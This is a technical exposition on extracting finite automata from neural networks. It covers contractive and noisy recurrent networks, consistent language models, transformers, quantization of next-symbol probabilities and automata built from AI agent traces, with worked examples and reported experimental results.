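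For a trained network, the proof requires that no transitions are missing. For each cell and symbol, we use the image bounds from the previous method to compute a box that contains the image, then add a transition to every cell the box touches. The network may never make some of these transitions, such as the one from cell 0.90 to cell 0.89 on b in the counter example network, but they can only cause false alarms.

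To prove that the network accepts every string of some kind, we have to show that all of the automaton's paths for those strings end in accepting cells. This is the stronger condition discussed for the automata M_i.

### Networks that forget old input

In a contractive network, the last few symbols nearly determine the hidden state. If each symbol shrinks distances by at least a factor ρ below 1, and no two hidden states are more than D apart, then after k common symbols they are at most

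ρ^k D

apart. In the earlier example, with ρ = 0.5, D = 2 and a tolerance of 0.01, k = 8 was enough, because it brings the distance down to about 0.008.

This can turn a test on short strings into a guarantee for every length. With a two-symbol alphabet, we run the network on all 256 strings of length 8 and measure how far each final hidden state is from the boundary between accepting and rejecting. If every distance is more than 0.008, the network gives any longer string the same answer as it gives the string's last eight symbols alone. An automaton that also records the answers for the 255 shorter strings has 511 states before minimization and matches the network on every input.

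For example, a leaky version of the counter network starts at x = 0 and replaces x with x/2 + 1/2 on a and with x/2 − 1/2 on b. Like the counter network, it accepts if |x| is below 1/4. Once it has read three more symbols, all earlier input changes x by less than 1/8, which is just too little to move x across the acceptance boundary. The network therefore can't count, and it accepts exactly the empty string and the strings that end in aab or bba.

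The required memory grows quickly as ρ approaches 1. For ρ = 0.9 and the same tolerance, k is 51, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ strings of that length. For ρ = 0.99, k is 528.

To check the assumption, we need an upper limit on ρ. Suppose the update has the form tanh(Wx + b), with a separate vector b for each symbol. Then ρ is at most the spectral norm of the weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a distance, because tanh never increases the distance between two numbers. The assumption therefore holds whenever the spectral norm is below 1, though it can also hold when the norm is larger.

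Hammer and Tiňo proved that definite memory machines can approximate any contractive recurrent network arbitrarily well on input sequences of unbounded length. Conversely, each definite memory machine has a contractive network that simulates it exactly. They also showed that contractive networks with a fixed ρ are PAC learnable under any input distribution, which is not true of recurrent networks in general.

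The word "approximate" matters when the network's output is a yes or a no. Suppose the leaky network accepted if x were above 1/√2. For every k, one pattern of k final symbols leaves x so close to the threshold that the answer depends on earlier symbols. With k = 8, a machine that stores the last eight symbols can determine the answer for 255 of the 256 possible endings. Storing more symbols never eliminates the exception, and because 1/√2 is irrational, the language isn't even regular. A contraction therefore guarantees an exact automaton only if the hidden states also stay at least some fixed distance from the decision boundary.

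Contraction also excludes many useful networks. The two-state network that recognizes strings without a b has to remember a single b through any number of later a's. When it reads an a, its update pushes hidden numbers near zero apart, for instance from −0.1 and 0.1 to about −0.2 and 0.2.

### Bounded noise and Gaussian noise

If small disturbances affect the hidden state at every step, a network can't use arbitrarily fine distinctions. In the example counter network, a disturbance of 0.0001 can turn count 99 into count 100. Several theorems make this precise, and their conclusions depend strongly on whether the noise has a maximum size.

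Casey considered noise that moves the hidden state by no more than a fixed distance and required the network's answer always to be correct. His 1996 paper concluded that such a network can recognize only regular languages. Maass and Orponen pointed out in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that the proof was wrong. It relied on the claim that a closed and bounded set can contain only finitely many disjoint sets with nonempty interiors, but infinitely many disjoint intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. The proof also built on an earlier argument that already assumed the language was regular. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, restated the underlying theorem in more general form and gave a corrected proof, so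 the conclusion still holds.

Maass and Orponen proved a broader result. They require only that the network accept each string in the language with probability at least 1/2 + r and every other string with probability at most 1/2 − r, for some fixed r above 0. The language must then be regular for almost any continuous noise, however small. Their proof gives an explicit limit on the number of automaton states in terms of the noise and the size and dimension of the hidden-state space. In principle, this limit could serve as N in the length test.

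Maass and Orponen show that with bounded noise, every regular language still has a network that always answers correctly, as long as the noise stays below some positive limit. For example, suppose noise changes x by up to 0.2 after every symbol in the two-state network for strings without a b. If we widen the cells to run from 0.5 to 1.2 and from −1.2 to −0.5, each image still falls inside the correct cell after the noise. The two-state automaton then matches the noisy network on every input. Rounding errors in a program that runs this network are far smaller than 0.2, so the guarantee covers the program as well as the network in exact arithmetic.

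Gaussian noise has no maximum size. At every step, it has some chance of moving the hidden state to any part of the space, so no network can always be correct. *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, by Maass and Sontag, proved that a network with Gaussian noise can reliably recognize a language only if, for some r, the last r symbols determine whether any string of at least r symbols belongs to it. These are called definite languages, and they form a much smaller class than the regular languages. Any definite language can be recognized by some network with any chosen reliability short of certainty. The language of strings that begin with 0 is regular but not definite, so no network can reliably recognize it under this noise.

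Their proof is a contraction argument about probabilities. If the network starts from two different distributions over hidden states and reads the same symbols, each step multiplies the difference between the distributions by at most 1 − c, where c depends on the noise. This happens because the noise can move the network into the same part of the space from any hidden state. After enough steps, the probability of acceptance is nearly the same from both starting points. If c = 0.1 and the network must accept every input with probability either at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, the earlier input no longer affects the decision after seven steps. With c = 0.001, this takes 693 steps.

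The language of strings that contain no b is regular but not definite, so a network can recognize it with bounded noise but not with Gaussian noise. If each a has a 0.1% chance of moving the hidden number to the opposite cell, in either direction, the network has only about a 57% chance of being right after 1,000 a's, and that chance falls toward 50% as more a's follow.

These theorems describe which languages a noisy network can recognize. They don't show that a particular trained network recognizes any language reliably, which requires it to be reliable on strings of every length. If the noise is bounded, we can prove that it is by using cells whose images leave enough room for the noise, as in the example. Testing the network with added noise on short strings doesn't prove that it is reliable on longer ones.

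### Consistent language models

A language model allows a different kind of guarantee if it is consistent, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to all finite strings add up to 1. Some finite set of strings contains almost all of this probability, so long strings can't contribute a large difference in probability.

Marzouk and de la Higuera use this to decide whether a consistent network and a consistent probabilistic automaton differ by more than c on any string. The procedure goes through the strings in order and computes both probabilities for each. If the difference on a string exceeds c, it stops and reports that string. Otherwise it stops once the strings checked so far have a total probability of more than 1 − c under both models. Each remaining string then has a probability below c under both, so the difference on it is also below c. Repeating the procedure with smaller values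 of c approximates the greatest difference as closely as we like.

The one-state automaton that gives the string of n a's the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ assigns a total probability of 127/128 to the seven strings of length 0 to 6. With c = 0.01, these strings are enough for the automaton, although the network may need more. The same reasoning also bounds the sum of all the differences, because the unlisted strings can add at most 2c to it.

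The guarantee is weak for any individual long string. Two models could give a string of 50 symbols probabilities of 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²⁰, which differ by a factor of 100,000 but by less than 10⁻¹⁵ in absolute terms. Acceptors don't assign probabilities to strings, so this approach works for them only with a separate distribution over inputs, as in a PAC test.

Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can check the assumption of consistency for all ReLU networks. In one of their constructions, the probability of ending the string shrinks so fast that all finite strings together receive less than 15% of the total probability, unless a signal from a simulated computation reverses the trend. They also show that even for networks known to be consistent, the most probable string can be longer than any computable bound, so no formula can predict when the procedure above will finish, although it always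 does.

A minimum probability of stopping removes both problems. If the network ends the string with probability at least p at every step, strings longer than n symbols have a total probability of at most (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, which goes to zero as n grows. With p = 0.01, strings of more than 458 symbols have a total probability below 0.01. A network whose hidden values stay between −1 and 1 and feed a softmax output always has such a minimum, because its output scores are bounded. We can calculate a value for p from the output weights without running the network.

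## Applying the definitions to transformers and language models

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, has no hidden state of fixed size to divide into cells. For each new token (a word or piece of a word), it looks back over its whole input. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write out the computation for one layer. Each token i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, and the newest token n also has a query vector qₙ. The layer's output is a weighted average of the values,

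hₙ = (Σ vᵢ e^(qₙ·kᵢ)) / (Σ e^(qₙ·kᵢ)),

where both sums run from token 1 to token n. The next query will weight the old tokens differently, so the model has to keep all their keys and values. Its record therefore grows with every token.

The output vector can't replace the missing hidden state. Suppose a one-layer transformer imitates the counter example network. It weights all tokens equally, the value of a is 1, the value of b is −1, and a start marker in front of every input has value 0. After n symbols with count c, its output is

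h = c / (n + 1),

and it accepts if |h| is below 1/20. This transformer agrees with the counter example network on all strings up to length 20, and its first error is to accept strings such as a¹¹b¹⁰, where h is 1/22.

The empty string and (ab)¹⁰ both give h = 0. Appending an a changes h to 1/2 for the empty string and to 1/22 for (ab)¹⁰, so the transformer rejects a but accepts (ab)¹⁰a. Two strings with equal output vectors can therefore get different answers after the same continuation, which can't happen with equal hidden states in a recurrent network. Even a cell that contains a single point can have several successors for the same input symbol.

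### The context window as a length bound

A language model processes at most K tokens at a time, a limit called its context window. If the model cannot be run on longer inputs, K is a bound on input length, and some cover automaton for n = K matches the model on every input of at most K tokens.

The model may instead drop the oldest token when the window is full. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, show that it is then equivalent to a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present state and on fixed probabilities. The states are the strings that fit in the window. With V tokens, there are

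V + V² + … + V^K

of them, not counting the empty string. For V = 2 and K = 3, this gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From 01, the chain moves to 010 or 011. From 011, it moves to 110 or 111, because the leading 0 drops out. Zekri and colleagues filled in the 14 × 14 transition table of a small trained model by prompting it with every state. The table describes the model's behavior at any length, since no token older than the last three can affect the next one.

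This kind of description is exact but not very useful. For V = 2 and K = 18, it has 524,286 states, while the smallest cover automaton of the counter example network for that length has 19. Filling in the table requires running the model on every string, so looking up an answer saves no work. The table also lists each string separately, even if the model treats thousands of them alike. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero transitions. GPT-3's training data contained 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

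*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that most of these strings make no sense as language. It estimates that the number of meaningful contexts is proportional to V × b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that can plausibly follow a given context. If b is 10 and V is 50,000, a window of only 20 tokens still has about 5 × 10²³ such contexts. Leaving out the other strings also changes what the automaton must match, because its behavior on unusual inputs is then unconstrained. In da Silva and Yovine's bracket experiment, the automaton had 53 states or 2, depending on whether a similar restriction was applied.

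### Extracting from an imitator or from the transformer

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, used the hidden state of a second network in place of the one that transformers lack. They trained BERT, a transformer that can classify whole inputs, on 16 regular languages, using on the order of a thousand strings of various lengths for each, about half of them in the language. BERT summarizes a string in the vector of a special marker token, from which it computes its answer. Zhang and colleagues then trained a recurrent network to produce the same final vector and answer, and applied Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's splitting on demand to the recurrent network.

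For eight languages, the transformer learned the language perfectly, and the imitator and the automaton both agreed with it on every string. Some of the other results follow.

| Language | Transformer agrees with language | Imitator agrees with transformer | Automaton agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Tomita 5 | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
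| Binary multiples of 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity (odd number of 1's) | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The parity result is surprising. If all three figures come from the same strings, the automaton agrees with the imitator on at most 50.3% of them, even though it was extracted from the imitator. One possible explanation is that the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer, which a one-state automaton could reproduce.

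For languages that the transformer learned poorly, the automata had around 30 states, while the languages typically need fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers memorize particular sequences instead of learning the rule. But the extra states could also come from the imitator.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object to the imitator for a related reason. The cells divide the imitator's hidden states, so the automaton's states correspond to the imitator's, not to anything in the transformer. This objection affects any claim about how the transformer works inside, but not the last column of the table, which compares the automaton's answers directly with the transformer's.

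Adriaensen and Maene consider the imitator unnecessary, since a transformer that recognizes a regular language must already compute something equivalent to the automaton's state for each prefix. They query the transformer directly and divide its activations just before the final output layer into cells. These activations don't determine the next ones, so to find a cell's successor, they add a symbol to a stored prefix and run the transformer again. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) notes that earlier work on simulating automata with transformers also connected output vectors to automaton states, through a function called a state encoder.

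The extracted automata are Moore machines, which have an output at each state. A DFA is a Moore machine with two outputs, accept and reject. In the main experiment, the transformer had to output the state of the language's own automaton after every symbol, so there were as many outputs as states.

Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on 10,000 strings of length 32 per language and tested them on 1,000 strings of length 100. The percentages below cover the last ten positions of the test strings and are averages over three training runs.

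| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Automaton's agreement with transformer | Runs that gave the correct machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1's | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets nested to depth 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Position on a row of three squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Strings that start with 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Parity | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

The transformers trained on parity made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. Two of the three extractions finished within a quarter of a second and returned the correct machine for parity, because the search had examined only short strings, on which the transformer was right. The third extraction reached its 30-second limit. An extraction can therefore finish quickly with a small automaton and still miss most of what the transformer does at length 100.

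In another experiment, the training data contained only accepted strings. The transformers trained on strings of 1's had an accuracy of 0% on the last ten positions, because their training data had no examples of what follows a 0. The extracted machines agreed with the transformers on 100% of those positions. These machines lacked the state that rejects every string after its first 0, so they described the transformers correctly even though the transformers had learned the wrong language.

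Neither method gives a guarantee for longer inputs. The cell-by-cell proof for recurrent networks needs an update function from one hidden state to the next, which a transformer lacks. The imitator has one, but a proof about the imitator may not hold for the transformer.

### Treating similar probabilities as equal

After each prefix, a language model assigns a probability to every next symbol, including a stop symbol. Two prefixes are strictly equivalent only if these probabilities are identical after every continuation, which is rare in a trained network. The probabilities therefore need their own quantization, in addition to any division of the hidden states.

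Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, extract probabilistic automata, in which each state has its own next-symbol probabilities. Their learning algorithm treats two distributions as equal if no symbol's probability differs by more than a tolerance t.

To see the effect, we can turn the counter example network into a language model. It stops with probability 0.2 after every prefix, and otherwise tends to bring its count back toward zero. With x = c / (1 + |c|) as before, the probabilities of the next symbol are

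P(a) = 0.4(1 − x) and P(b) = 0.4(1 + x).

| Count | P(a) | P(b) | P(stop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

With t = 0.2, the probabilities for two neighboring counts never differ by more than t, and neighboring counts remain neighbors whatever follows. The empty string and a are therefore equal within the tolerance after every continuation, and so are a and aa. But the empty string and aa are not, since P(a) is 0.40 after one and 0.13 after the other. The relation isn't transitive, so t alone doesn't determine the groups, and a could be grouped with either the empty string or aa.

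Weiss and colleagues require every two prefixes in a group to be equal within the tolerance. They also split groups until each symbol leads from any given group to only one group. In this example, if counts 0 and 1 shared a group, reading the symbol "a" would lead to counts 1 and 2, which would then also have to share a group, and so on without end.

A larger t usually gives fewer states, but the change can be abrupt. With t = 0.4, one state is enough for the counting language model. That state gives a and b a probability of 0.4 each, and the model's P(a) always lies between 0 and 0.8. With any smaller t, no finite automaton stays within the tolerance on all inputs. A finite automaton reading a's must eventually loop, so two prefixes with counts arbitrarily far apart lead to the same state. Adding enough b's to both brings one count far below zero while the other is still far above it, and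 the automaton is still in the same state for both. The model's P(a) is close to 0.8 in one case and close to 0 in the other, and no single value is within t of both.

Weiss and colleagues saw a similar jump in an LSTM trained on a task from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol of a sequence. With t = 0.1, the algorithm accepted an automaton with one state, whose most likely next symbol differed from the network's in 37.6% of predictions. With t = 0.05, it returned an automaton with 152 states, which differed in 9.3%. They also switched off two other thresholds for the second run, so the lower tolerance may not explain the whole change.

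Those thresholds are also part of the target. They make the algorithm ignore low-probability symbols and continuations, usually those below 0.01. In the counting language model, P(a) falls below 0.01 once the count reaches 40, so the algorithm would not normally explore higher counts. The result would be close to a capped counter, with a cap that depends on the threshold.

The extracted automaton is guaranteed to be within the tolerance on every prefix in the learner's table. For other inputs, Weiss and colleagues rely on up to 500 random samples, which support at most a PAC guarantee. On three small languages in which the next symbol can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back, they recovered automata with the correct number of states (9, 5 and 4). Models that use at most the last five symbols predicted a different symbol from the network 12% to 19% of the time. But these models did better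 than the extracted automata on most of the SPiCe tasks drawn from real data. Weiss and colleagues note that their algorithm can also query a transformer, but that the analogy between network states and automaton states then no longer holds.

### Dividing probabilities into intervals

*Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treats two distributions as equal if each symbol's probability falls in the same interval in both. This relation is transitive, so it gives a unique partition. *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (2022) had already used this kind of quantization to learn probabilistic automata.

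Distributions in the same class differ by at most 1/κ in the probability of any symbol, but similar distributions may be in different classes. With five equal intervals, probabilities of 0.199 and 0.201 fall in different intervals, although 0.201 and 0.399 fall in the same one. Weiss and colleagues chose a tolerance partly because intervals can be too strict at their edges.

For the counting language model, one interval gives one state and two intervals give infinitely many. The probabilities of a and b are both below 0.5 only when the count is 0, so a continuation that brings one of two different counts to zero distinguishes them, as in the original network.

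Unlike a tolerance, intervals also preserve the link between classes and states that the Myhill–Nerode theorem provides for acceptors. Carrasco and colleagues give the example of a model over the single symbol a that gives a probability of 0.4 after some lengths and 0.6 after all others. A one-state automaton that always gives 0.5 is within a tolerance of 0.15 everywhere. But if the gaps between the lengths with 0.4 keep growing, infinitely many prefixes differ from one another by more than the tolerance on some continuation, so counting distinguishable prefixes does not give the size of the smallest automaton.

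The right quantization depends on how someone uses the model. If a program always picks the most likely symbol, it is enough to treat distributions as equal when they have the same top symbol. Carrasco and colleagues discuss this relation too. Some systems report only the probability of a whole string, and *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) infers next-symbol probabilities from these string probabilities.

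### Weighted automata and other recent targets

Agarwal and colleagues combine a length bound with a condition on longer strings. They aim to turn a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, which multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products.

They first rewrite attention as a recurrent computation that keeps running totals for the numerator and denominator of hₙ. However, these totals use the newest token's query, so they have to start again when another token arrives. In their one-layer model, a query depends only on its token, so keeping separate totals for every possible token would solve this. In a deeper transformer, queries also depend on all the preceding tokens.

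The next step uses a table with one row per prefix and one column per suffix, each up to length θ. Each entry is the network's output on the prefix followed by the suffix. An exact weighted automaton needs as many states as the rank of the full, infinite table. For the example counter network with θ = 9, the table has 1,023 rows and 1,023 columns, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Rows with the same count are identical, and the 19 different rows are linearly independent, so this table's rank is 19. This is also the size of the smallest cover automaton for n = 18, the length of the longest string in the table.

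Agarwal and colleagues assume that strings longer than θ have a total probability of at most δ under the target distribution. If the automaton and the recurrent network differ by at most γ in total on strings up to length θ, their bound on the automaton's distance from the target distribution is the network's own distance plus γ + 2δ. The bound also requires the automaton to give little total weight to strings longer than θ, which agreement on shorter strings doesn't ensure. Weiss and colleagues point out that automata built with this method need not define a probability distribution.

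The table grows exponentially with θ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has about 2.5 billion rows. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on real transformers.

In their 2026 extractions, Spieker and colleagues used a length bound, and da Silva and Yovine used the transformer's answers to queries. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* uses clusters of a recurrent network's hidden states.

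### Automata from agent traces

A language model that works as an agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching files, editing them and running a program. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, published in August, build automata from records of such runs, called traces. They don't query the model or look at its activations. The method has four steps:

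1. It turns each message in a trace into an activity, such as "search" or "edit".
2. It builds a prefix tree of all the traces.
3. It merges all nodes that the same activity leads to.
4. It removes transitions that occur only once, unless a state has no other transition.

The state is therefore the latest activity, so there is one state per activity plus a start state. No cell can have conflicting successors, because the next activity is the next state. On twelve public datasets, the automata had 7 to 43 states.

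The choice of activities acts as a quantization of the agent's behavior. For an airline customer-service agent, Cho and colleagues obtained an automaton with 6 states when activities recorded only the role of each message, such as user, assistant or tool, and one with 18 states when they recorded which tool the agent called. The 6-state automaton shows that the agent alternates between calling tools and receiving results, but only the 18-state one can show whether the agent looked up a booking immediately before changing it.

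Before the last step removes any transitions, the automaton allows every observed trace and usually more. For example, merging the two search nodes in the trace "user, search, edit, search, execute" also allows "user, search, execute". The automaton can still miss things the agent could do but didn't do in the observed traces. Cho and colleagues calculate that about 693 independent traces are enough to observe all 51 transitions of a coding agent with 95% confidence, if each transition occurs in at least 1% of traces. A safety audit may need to find rarer behavior, and removing transitions that occur only once can hide it.

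A state that stores only the latest activity can't count. Suppose an agent opens and closes files, and its traces include "open, close" and "open, open, close, close". The automaton then also accepts "open, close, close", where the agent closes a file that isn't open. It usually rejects traces with rearranged activities, because they contain consecutive pairs that the agent never produced. On the eight datasets of real traces with outcome labels, the automata rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled traces and between 61% and 98% of traces missing a single activity.

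Cho and colleagues also built an automaton from the combined traces of four language models on the same customer-service tasks, and it could follow each model's traces completely. They take this as evidence that the tools and instructions shape an agent's behavior more than the choice of model does. The evidence is limited, because an automaton built from all four models' traces will allow nearly everything that any of them did. A better test is to build the automaton from one model's traces and run it on another's. In that test, it could follow 96% to 99% of the activities on average, depending on the type of task.
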